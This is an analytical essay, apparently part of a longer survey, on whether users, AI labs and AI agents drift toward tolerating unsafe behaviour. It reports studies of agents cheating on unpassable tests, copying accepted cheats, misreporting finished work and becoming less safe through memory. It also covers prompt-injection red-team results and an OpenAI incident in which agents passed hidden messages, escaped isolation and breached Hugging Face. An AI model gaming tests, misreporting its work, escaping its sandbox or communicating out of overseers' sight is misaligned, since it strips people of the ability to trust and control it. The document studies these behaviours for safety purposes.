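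In practical drift, people know less about the deviation than they did in Vaughan's account of Challenger. NASA's engineers recorded the erosion, discussed it and approved it, while the units in Iraq mostly didn't know how far the others had moved from the rules. The Bedford pilots fall between the two cases. Each could see that the other wasn't doing the check, and neither seems to have objected, but there was no meeting or paperwork. The recorder can't show whether they thought the check was pointless or had stopped thinking about it.

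The two Bedford pilots fit the definition of normalization of deviance fairly well. They departed from a written standard on one flight after another until the departure was how they normally flew. Vaughan's cases involved hundreds of people and years of formal reviews, but Bedford shows that a crew of two is enough for both normalization and plan continuation. To tell the patterns apart, an investigator has to check whether the departure was repeated and the working standard moved with it, however many people were involved.

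## Do people grow more tolerant of what their AI agents do?

People check their AI agents less closely as they get used to them. It is harder to tell whether people also come to accept worse behavior, because most studies record how often people approve an agent's actions and not whether those actions deserved approval. A similar question arises about the companies that build agents, one of which has openly loosened its written safety commitments without claiming that the risk had shrunk.

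### What changes with experience

Most of the data comes from coding agents, which run commands and change files on a programmer's computer. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Code, originally asked permission by default before doing either. A user who tires of the requests can tell it to stop asking about one kind of command, or let it do everything without asking, which programmers call "YOLO mode".

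Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined people who had signed up for Claude Code after September 19, 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.

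The users at the far end of those curves are an unusual group. Anthropic published the study on February 18, 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day or more. Users who came to distrust the agent had probably stopped using it long before, so some of the apparent growth in trust may only reflect who stayed.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93 percent of individual requests, and Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97 percent. The two figures may cover different sets of users, so the rise is weak evidence of a trend. Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run some kind of command without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five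 weeks. Almost all of those users had allowed either any command or any program in a language such as Python. An agent that can write and run Python programs can do nearly anything, so some users have probably allowed more than they realized.

People also become more lenient about agents' finished work. Programmers propose changes to a shared project in "pull requests", which someone else reviews before the changes go in. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by agents. These reviewers approved 27.9 percent in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while the share in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller over the seven months of the study. In the same projects, approval of pull requests written by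 humans fell from 37.8 percent in January 2025 to 29.1 percent in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient with everyone.

### Slipping standards or better supervision

These users' standards may be slipping because nothing bad has happened to them. They may also have learned that approving every step is a poor way to supervise, and started watching the agent instead. Anthropic favors the second explanation, taking the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. It argues that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters.

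Several findings support Anthropic's view. The users who approve 97 percent of individual commands reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents, so they still push back on the larger decisions. Inside Anthropic, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while employee interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed 115, and found that they adjusted their scrutiny to the situation. They were fairly comfortable with limited, low-risk access but stricter about sensitive data, destructive commands and anything outside the task. People who had lowered their standards for everything would not be so selective. But the practitioners checked less when they were short of time, and they were often unsure what agents did out of view, which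 limits how effective their oversight can be.

The interruptions are weaker evidence than they seem. A user who has switched off approvals can correct the agent only by interrupting it, so some of the extra interruptions just replace refusals. Anthropic adds that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks. Of the reasons for interrupting that it sampled, 32 percent were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17 percent were that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Rule-breaking by the agent was not among the common reasons it listed. Users were evidently paying attention to the work, but perhaps not to its safety.

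A 97 percent approval rate doesn't show carelessness either, because a perfectly careful user will approve 99 percent of requests if 99 percent are harmless. To find out whether people are checking, somebody has to slip in a request that they ought to refuse.

Anthropic studied this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent did when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

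This is the most direct evidence that a run of harmless approvals makes people less careful, but it has limits. Anthropic published it to justify replacing the approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. The decline also happened within single sessions, which looks more like fatigue than a lasting change in what people accept. And about 83 percent approved the dangerous command even early on, so most of the failure was present before they had much time to get used to the agent.

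Fatigue can still have lasting effects, because a user who clicks "don't ask again" when tired also changes what the agent may do in later sessions and never has to reconsider the choice. Partly for this reason, Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences. Writing the rules in advance may not help much. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Their rules blocked fewer actions that went beyond the user's request than step-by-step approval or automated review did, and people explicitly approved most of those actions when asked.

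If people have limited attention, asking them for approval less often could be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this from a model rather than human data, but Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose people refuse 5 percent of dangerous commands when the agent asks about everything, and 17 percent when it rarely asks. Showing them only the requests a filter selects would then lead them to refuse more dangerous commands overall, as long as the filter catches at least three in ten of the dangerous ones.

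The pull request data is even harder to interpret. Reviewers' comments fell from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79, and those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers were checking the code less carefully, arguing that people who had learned to trust the agents would approve more but look just as hard. That seems doubtful, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to write, and someone with good reason to trust the code can reasonably spend less time on it. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality, and the agents' makers updated the agents during the study. They concede that if the code improved, the rise in approval would be rational.

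Reports of harm have the same weakness as accident records. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them (28 percent) the user had approved every action in advance. By comparison, a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with permission checks off. The two figures may cover different products, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no clear sign that users who approve everything in advance fare worse than others.

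A better study would plant dangerous requests in the same people's real work over a year, with their employers' consent. If they still refused as many at the end, the growth in automatic approval would look like better supervision, but if they refused fewer even when rested, they would have become more tolerant.

### When nobody has attacked yet

In the December 2025 essay that Willison recommended, Johann Rehberger argues that companies have already lowered their standards. Language models don't always follow their instructions, especially when an attacker can influence what they read, yet vendors increasingly let model output trigger consequential actions. Usually this goes well, so vendors and their customers relax their guard or drop human oversight altogether, reasoning that "it worked last time". Rehberger thinks they are mistaking the absence of a successful attack for robust security.

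A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety for an AI agent than it was for the shuttle. Every launch put the O-rings under pressure, but an agent reading an ordinary web page faces no prompt injection. Suppose one page in a million contains hidden instructions, and the agent obeys them one time in five. A user whose agent reads 10,000 pages has about a 1-in-500 chance of a successful attack, and will almost certainly conclude that the agent is safe. If attackers then make hidden instructions a thousand times more common, the same user should expect about two successful attacks in the next 10,000 pages.

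Vendors can learn more by hiring people to attack their products. In July 2026 the testing firm Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on several agents. Against OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83 percent of the attempts succeeded with its automated reviewer on, and 19.03 percent succeeded with full access and no reviewer. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer soon afterward. The results fit part of Rehberger's argument, because a product can seem safe to nearly everyone who uses it while known attacks still work about one time in 17. They don't show that OpenAI tolerated the weakness because nobody had exploited it.

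None of the 720 attempts worked on Anthropic's latest models with their own automated check, called auto mode. This is better evidence than a clean record in ordinary use, because the attackers were trying to break in. But the attempts weren't all independent, since each of the 72 scenarios was tried ten times. If each scenario counts as one test, the arithmetic used earlier for the shuttle would put the true rate of successful attacks below about 4 percent, compared with about 0.4 percent for 720 independent tests. The attacks were also tuned against an older model, so attackers who had studied the new ones might do better.

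Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team users in August 2026, removing a human check as Rehberger had predicted vendors would. The company argued that the check didn't work, not that its agents had caused no incidents. It kept a log of cases in which they had deleted remote copies of code, uploaded an engineer's access token, or tried to alter a live database.

The argument still depends on the baseline. Anthropic compared auto mode with what users actually do, and users catch little. It had admitted in its earlier post that the automated check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. Comparing a safeguard with distracted users instead of careful ones sets a lower standard. That is reasonable if nobody can keep carefully reviewing hundreds of requests a day, and Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to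 live systems.

### Four mechanisms in AI laboratories

Emilio Barkett and three colleagues criticize AI developers more broadly in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They study the Challenger disaster, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, and find four mechanisms that they think also operate in AI laboratories.

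Production pressure comes from competition between a few companies and from the rivalry between the United States and China. A safety test that might delay a release starts to look like an obstacle, and the burden of proof shifts to whoever is urging caution. False assurance arises when a model passes its tests and nothing terrible follows its release. Developers take this as evidence that both the model and the tests are sound, and it becomes the baseline for the next, stronger model. Structural secrecy arises because safety teams, product teams and executives have different information and incentives, so a worrying result may never reach someone who can act on it. Independent oversight is weak because the laboratories write, carry out and enforce the policies that are supposed to restrain them. The paper compares this to the 737 MAX, for which Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis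 on the FAA's behalf.

The first two mechanisms fit more easily than the others. Structural secrecy, in Vaughan's sense, hides how serious a problem is. Part of the paper's evidence for it is the public resignations of safety researchers who complained that their employers put products first, but those researchers understood the problem and lost the argument. Barkett and colleagues call the fourth mechanism the "erosion" of oversight, which implies that oversight used to be stronger, but they also describe AI governance as embryonic. This matters because normalization needs an original standard to depart from, and if the only standard is whatever the industry currently does, nothing it does will count as deviant.

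Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they chose accidents investigators had documented thoroughly, which can show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. Failures of AI systems are also harder to measure than an eroded O-ring. They note that AI laboratories employ large safety teams and talk about these dangers far more than NASA or Boeing did, but they argue that awareness isn't enough if the structure stays the same. The most important limit is that the evidence is equally consistent with normalization and with organizations learning under difficult conditions, and the full record of normalization exists only after a disaster.

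They propose distinguishing learning from normalization by reading successive versions of the laboratories' safety policies. A company that is learning should revise its policy in response to new information about safety, while one that is normalizing deviance should revise it in response to competition, with looser procedures and increasingly entrenched provisions for adjusting to what rivals do.

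### Trying the check on Anthropic's pause pledge

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of promises about catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons. If a model reached a defined level of capability, the company would add stricter safeguards, and it would pause development and release if it couldn't. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. It now lists the measures it will take whatever other companies do separately from stronger measures that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to adopt alone.

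In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its capability levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had moved slowly on AI safety. Third, some of the safeguards it might need later were more than any one company could achieve alone. The research organization RAND had judged the strongest level of security for a model "currently not possible".

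Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts more weight on competition. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others kept going, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reported that the company had also blamed "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

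So by Anthropic's own account, competition explains much of the February change. The company did not say it had found its models safer than it had thought. It did learn, from two and a half years of trying to apply the policy, that the thresholds were vague and some safeguards were out of reach. But one revision can't settle the question, because the check is meant for a series of revisions.

| Revision | What became looser | What became stricter | Anthropic's stated reason |
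|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Up to six months between full evaluations, instead of three. An AI able to copy itself and survive on its own no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically | A new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Staff must argue that a model is well short of each threshold | Frequent tests crowded out better ones, and fixed tests went out of date |
| March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | A new threshold for helping state weapons programs | Thresholds don't come in neat levels |
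| May 2025 | The current security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Nothing listed | The threats in question did not warrant it |
| February 2026 | No commitment to pause. The strongest security measures become recommendations | Regular public risk reports, a public list of safety goals, and outside review in some cases | Rivals, vague thresholds and slow governments |

Anthropic gave technical reasons for the first three revisions, which mostly tightened some rules while loosening others, as one would expect from a company that was learning. The May 2025 change is harder to judge because Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month that it first put that level of safeguards into effect. Staff may have relaxed a rule because they would otherwise have had to meet it, or they may have examined the rule closely for the first time and found part of it pointless.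 All of the stated reasons come from Anthropic, so a proper check would compare the dates of the revisions with those of rivals' releases and new test results.

One provision does develop as the paper predicts for normalization. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund trace an escape clause through the policy's versions. In 2023 it let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In 2026 the behavior of rivals became one of the principles underlying the whole policy.

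Critics disagree about how much the change matters. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some no longer believe any laboratory's safety promises. Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first, and they still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard and the escape clause had always made the pledge conditional. They also accept its argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a strict one that the company wouldn't follow.

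The February revision doesn't quite fit either of the two answers the check allows. The engineers Vaughan studied sincerely believed that flying with eroded seals was safe. Anthropic said openly that the risk to society might be too high and that it might carry on anyway, because stopping alone could make things worse. That is a deliberate trade-off under competitive pressure, and people can make one without coming to see the danger as normal.

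Anthropic has promised a risk report every three to six months, including an account of any gap between its safeguards and what it recommends for the industry. A gap that draws protests in the first report may seem normal by the sixth. Anthropic changed the policy again within weeks and lists three further versions by May 26, 2026.

### Doubts about the strongest models

Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their companies' strongest unreleased models can be safely released, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The November Axios report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who described models that were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.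 Several feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed the training of a recent model to improve security.

The sources were anonymous, and people who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues. But if the report is roughly right, many people at these companies have not come to see uncontrollable behavior as normal. The people who make the decisions still may have, since the shuttle flew even though Thiokol's engineers were alarmed.

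The companies have so far held these models back, which is the opposite of accepting an anomaly and flying again. But they use them internally, and Axios reports that unreleased models were responsible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Some employees favor reserving the strongest models for use inside the companies. Staff would then decide to deploy them many times a day, and nobody would have to make the case that they were safe before a public release, because there wouldn't be one.

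## Do AI agents themselves press on, or carry tolerance from one run to the next?

Agents press on within a run, mainly when they have a record of earlier work to follow or a test they can't honestly pass. There is much less evidence that they stick with a losing choice because they made it. Since a new run starts with no memory, tolerance can only pass between runs through something that lasts, such as a memory file, a teammate's accepted work or more training. Experiments have made agents less safe by each of these routes, although one of the effects mostly disappeared as soon as a fresh agent took over.

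### Good money after bad

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, put OpenAI's model o4-mini through Staw's investment exercise. In 500 trials the model chose a company division to fund, learned that the division had done badly, and then split another $20 million between the divisions. It gave the failing division $4.65 million on average, compared with about $13 million from Staw's students. The model gave slightly more, $5.18 million, when a predecessor had made the first choice, whereas Staw found that people gave more when they had made the choice themselves.

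The same model behaved very differently in two other set-ups. When two copies of it discussed the second investment as equals, they escalated in 99.2 percent of trials, compared with 46.2 percent when one copy was in charge and the other only advised. The researchers also told the model that it was a finance executive who had championed the failing division for over twenty years, held stock options tied to it, and was going through a divorce with a child's tuition to pay. In that role, it gave the division an average of 69 percent of a $50 million budget. This may reveal little about the model's own judgment, because it might simply have written what a desperate executive would do. The result for two equals is harder to dismiss, though language models' tendency to agree with whoever they are talking to could account for some of it.

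o4-mini's training data probably included descriptions of Staw's experiment. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to separate real biases from remembered ones by running classic experiments in several versions, some of which named the experiment and some of which presented it as a routine task. In a conformity test, gpt-oss-120B never went along with a group's wrong answer when the task looked routine, but did so 83.3 percent of the time when the prompt said that this was a conformity experiment. The same model showed no sunk-cost effect in any version, whereas money already spent raises people's rate of continuing by about 35 percentage points. That was only one model, but Bose also cites a study of eight others that found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects.

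By contrast, *CogBias* (2026) cites work by Malberg and colleagues in which models recommended continuing with failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs. The effect seems to depend on the model and the wording, so it would be a mistake to assume that agents have inherited it from people.

### Dead ends and old instructions

These experiments involve a decision or two, whereas an agent at work has a transcript of everything it has done so far. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested how a transcript affects what an agent does next. They gave agents a question about a fictional world, a search tool, and a made-up record of ten searches that had followed a dead end. Other agents got a record of the same length and structure that did not favor any line of search. Each agent then had 12 more actions to find a better line of search.

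After the neutral record, eight of the nine models always found one. The dead-end record lowered the rate for seven of those eight by between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next fell much further, from 87 to 23.5 percent. Describing the dead-end searches as the agent's own work rather than a previous assistant's made no detectable difference. Unlike Staw's students, who escalated when the failing choice was their own, these agents seem to have been following the recorded searches more than defending a decision.

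*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) offers an explanation of why small models often repeat a command they have just seen fail. The software that runs an agent normally adds the failed command and its error message to the transcript and asks the model to continue. The error message is a reason to try something else, but language models also tend to copy text in the transcript, which now includes the failed command. In the study's measurements, the tendency to copy outweighed the effect of the error message by a median of 7 to 1. This effect has no close parallel in the research on flight crews.

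An agent can also keep pursuing a goal after it has changed, or stray from one that still applies. Arike and colleagues, in *Technical Report* (2025), called the second problem goal drift and found it in every agent they tested over long tasks. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. The agents ran a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximize profit, while messages from stakeholders pressed them to favor companies with low emissions. All the models except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the goal for 30 steps. But when the researchers gave them a transcript in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several drifted too, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal.

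Other versions of the experiment look more like plan continuation. In one, agents were told to favor low emissions for a while and then switch to profit. Most agents that took over from GPT-4o-mini after the switch put new money into profitable companies but didn't sell the environmental stocks they already held. In another, the researchers rewrote the goal after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while a version of Claude that reasons at length before acting mostly switched. The researchers edited the original instructions without announcing the change, and the agent's own transcript still showed it pursuing the old goal, which made the change harder to notice. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

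Orasanu and Martin's distinction between misreading a situation and choosing the wrong action also applies to agents. Xiao and Yu had a user suggest a wrong answer and ask the agent to check it. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna fell by 43.5 points, mostly because its searches found evidence against that answer much less often. MiniMax M2.5 usually found and opened the evidence, but in about 45 percent of those cases it still seems to have given the user's answer. The suggestion had no detectable effect on three of the Claude models. An agent's log shows which documents it opened, so investigators can tell the two kinds of error apart more easily than the NTSB could from the Little Rock cockpit recording.

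### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

A harsher test is to give agents a task they can't complete. Researchers write a programming problem in which one of the automatic tests contradicts the instructions, so correct code fails it. An agent can report the contradiction or cheat, for example by writing code that returns the expected answer for that one input. Researchers call such cheating "reward hacking".

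Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave such problems to 1,260 agents running seven models. They told each agent that it had already failed three times and that the team lead had criticized it. In teams where no teammate mentioned cheating, 62.9 percent of the agents cheated. In the same researchers' earlier work, the rate ranged from 0 to 100 percent depending on the model.

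Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found a much lower rate of 7 percent among GPT-5.6 Luna agents working alone. Their instructions explicitly allowed them to give up by writing "ABORT" and explaining if they couldn't complete the task. The models also differed, so we can't tell what caused the gap between the two studies. Vaid also found that a single sentence could greatly increase cheating. Among agents with no earlier work to look at, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, compared with 4 of 68 who had not read this.

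Agents also cheat on tasks that nobody has rigged. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to finish, and some of the apparently successful runs on METR's long tasks involved cheating. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It mostly saw agents trying to finish the task or get credit for it.

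Cheating can make a model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR's estimate for that model ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how the evaluators treated its cheating. The model cheated at a higher rate than any publicly tested model before it.

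This is a looser kind of continuation than the one in aviation. The crew of Flight 1420 kept to their plan to land at Little Rock, whereas an agent that can't pass a test honestly usually drops its plan and finds another way to the same result. Sometimes agents don't persist at all. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from an AI safety group, describes models making up nonsensical excuses for stopping before a task is complete. The post relies mostly on its author's experience with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Stopping early with an excuse and cheating to pass a test both let an agent hand in something that looks finished. Redwood Research also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and other models seem to cheat because it raises their score.

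### How far the comparison with a pilot goes

An agent in the middle of a run is in some ways like a flight crew approaching a runway. It is already carrying out a plan, and evidence against the plan arrives a little at a time. It also chooses each step from a transcript that consists largely of its own earlier steps, so it continues by default, and the evidence for changing course has to outweigh all of that text.

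Fatigue is an obvious difference between people and AI agents. A long transcript might affect agents in a similar way, but in Xiao and Yu's study, adding a neutral record of ten steps made only one of nine models less likely to find a better line of search. Ten steps is not many, however, when agents now work for hours.

Agents also have no career to protect, but prompts about blame can still change what they do. In Ozer and colleagues' earlier study, a story of repeated failure and criticism was the only kind of pressure that raised cheating. The agents may have been reproducing a pattern from their training text, which is full of people who cut corners after being criticized, so the result doesn't show that they feared criticism.

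Training is probably the most important difference. Developers reward models for completing tasks, and an automatic check often determines what counts as complete. A model that stops and reports a problem may get no reward, while one that cheats without setting off the check gets the same reward as one that solved the task. An airline can also make arriving on time feel like success, but it trains its pilots to go around. For agents, pressing on may be what training selected for, so calling it a lapse in judgment can be misleading.

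The pilots at Little Rock were aboard the airplane themselves, so they wanted to land safely, and they seem to have thought they could. By contrast, Ozer and colleagues found in their earlier work that agents that cheated on faulty tests often recognized the conflict between the test and the instructions but didn't tell the user. Clearer warnings might help a crew that has misread a storm, but they would do less for an agent that recognizes the conflict and cheats anyway.

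### What the next run inherits

A shared file can carry tolerance into later runs. In Vaid's team experiments, agents worked in rounds and could open a file of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check had labeled each submission accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat raised cheating among GPT-4.1 agents from 9 to 86 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

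When agents who had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents who had not seen one. The gap was much smaller when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, at 39 versus 32 percent. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which cheating spread from neighbor to neighbor on one problem, but on the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

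Memory that builds up over many tasks seems to have stronger effects. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and saved the strategies it drew from them. The agent refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4 percent when given its saved strategies. Telling it to treat its memories only as references and to decide independently raised refusals to 66.9 percent.

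The change could also be sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, the agent's behavior stayed stable until about the sixtieth, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. This was one simulation with ten test questions at each check, so the timing may not mean much. The agent took one good outcome as a reason to repeat what it had done, as a flight crew might after landing safely in a storm.

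Agents can become less safe without an attacker or a harmful task. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents every 20 steps as they built up experience from harmless tasks in simulated homes and on websites. Their safety fell early on, and no model recovered its starting level. In longer tests of more than 800 steps, it continued to fall. An agent's memories can also affect unrelated work. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), agents that had taken notes on users seeking emotional support later became too kind as critics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem 55 percent of the time, up from 21 percent.

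Some of this evidence shows that memory can carry bad habits, but not that agents will form them unaided. *MemEvoBench* (2026) found that unsafe responses dropped substantially when researchers removed the memory, but the researchers had built that memory themselves to imitate one shaped by earlier runs. Shao and colleagues also wrote by hand the past experiences they gave to seven leading models. Several of the models then chose what had earned praise before over the user's interests in more than 60 percent of cases. Without the memories, none of the models did.

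What an agent saves to memory matters as much as whether it has one. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that save their "successful" runs and later look up the ones most similar to a new task. A run that broke a rule and pleased the customer would count as a success. Agents can also lose qualifications when they summarize their notes. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user's mild preference becomes stronger each time the agent rewrites its notes, until the agent acts against what the user wanted. NASA's briefings on the booster seals similarly lost detail as they moved up the organization.

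### Agents that grade their own work

In some systems, the agent also decides which of its own runs succeeded. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether models judge their own actions fairly. They asked ten models to rate code and other actions, sometimes in a new conversation and sometimes right after the model had produced them.

Models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. When they rated code in a new conversation, they scored a working piece above a broken one 99 percent of the time. That fell to 89 percent when they rated the code in the same response that produced it, mainly because they gave broken code higher ratings. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve code in which they had followed an attacker's hidden instructions. The bias did not appear for every model in every setting,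 and giving models more room to reason didn't consistently reduce it.

The bias was strong when the code appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier turn, but telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. Xiao and Yu found that it made no difference whose dead end an agent was following. However, they conveyed ownership by describing it in words, so their experiment might have underestimated how much agents defend their own work.

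If an agent judges its own run leniently and saves it as a success, the next run starts from a precedent that nobody else has checked. None of these studies tested the two steps together, so the size of the combined effect is unknown.

### Tolerance from further training

Further training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so its effects reach every later run, even one that starts with no notes. Shao and colleagues tested models that learn by inventing and solving their own coding problems. The models' safety fell gradually over 200 training steps, without the sudden drop seen with the customer-service agent's memory. Safety training afterward raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent. These were small models, and companies normally include safety training when they update their products.

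In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal propose that if safety tests are fixed and unreliable, a well-behaved system will generally go wrong after enough modifications, even if developers keep only the versions that pass. Each round would favor problems the tests miss. Their argument is mostly conceptual, and they doubt that it always holds.

### Does this count as normalization?

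Vaughan's account depends on a group's shared understanding of an anomaly and on official acceptance. A single agent with a memory file has neither, so calling a change in its behavior "normalization" uses the word more loosely than Vaughan does.

Vaid's teams come closer, because they had a written rule, a departure from it, and an acceptance that later members could see. After a teammate warned that the test was faulty, 82 percent of agents still cheated if the record labeled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 percent if the cheat had no label. One agent wrote in its reasoning that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable."

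Agents may also pick up a shared view that cheating is normal. When Ozer and colleagues had a scripted teammate admit to cheating and add that everyone does it, cheating rose only slightly, from 62.9 to 66.2 percent. But the share of cheaters who described it as normal rose from 3.4 to 13.7 percent, and they often presented it as the team's norm. They may have been repeating the teammate's line.

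An accepted cheat showed these agents that cheating was permitted, but it also showed them working code. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labeled it rejected, and when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. NASA's engineers already knew how to launch a shuttle, so the previous flight could only give them a reason to think launching was safe.

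The memory cases fit Snook's "practical drift" better than Vaughan's account, because the working standard moves without anyone deciding that it should. A later reader of NASA's reviews could find both the departure and the excuse for it. The customer-service agent had learned that refunds earn high ratings, but the lesson left out that the refund had been unreasonable. An engineer who read it might see nothing to object to and keep the agent running, relying on a changed standard without knowing it had changed.

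## How did OpenAI respond to its agents' misbehaviour between May and July 2026?

OpenAI fixed the security weaknesses its staff found and kept running the agents. The leaders in charge of incident response did not know at the time that agents had been leaving one another messages. Four days after testing resumed, agents broke into Hugging Face. The public record of these events is probably the fullest for any case of a company running its agents again after warnings, and it covers both the agents' reasoning and the staff's actions.

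The main account is a 37-page technical report that OpenAI published on August 26, 2026. In it, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI is blunter about its response in a shorter post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), where it writes that the signals "should" have done so.

### From the first note to the breach

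OpenAI trains and tests its models in isolated environments, and in most of them it intends each agent to work alone. But the agents shared a service that supplied software packages. On May 12, during a training run, an agent that needed a file it couldn't reach left a note on that service asking other agents for it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and added their own, and they began using the service as a message board.

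By May 26, agents had escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't describe any response to either.

On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a program through a particular weakness. They found agents using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop, and OpenAI gives no reason why. Agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before, but nobody seems to have discovered this until July 5, after the agents' activity had taken the service down.

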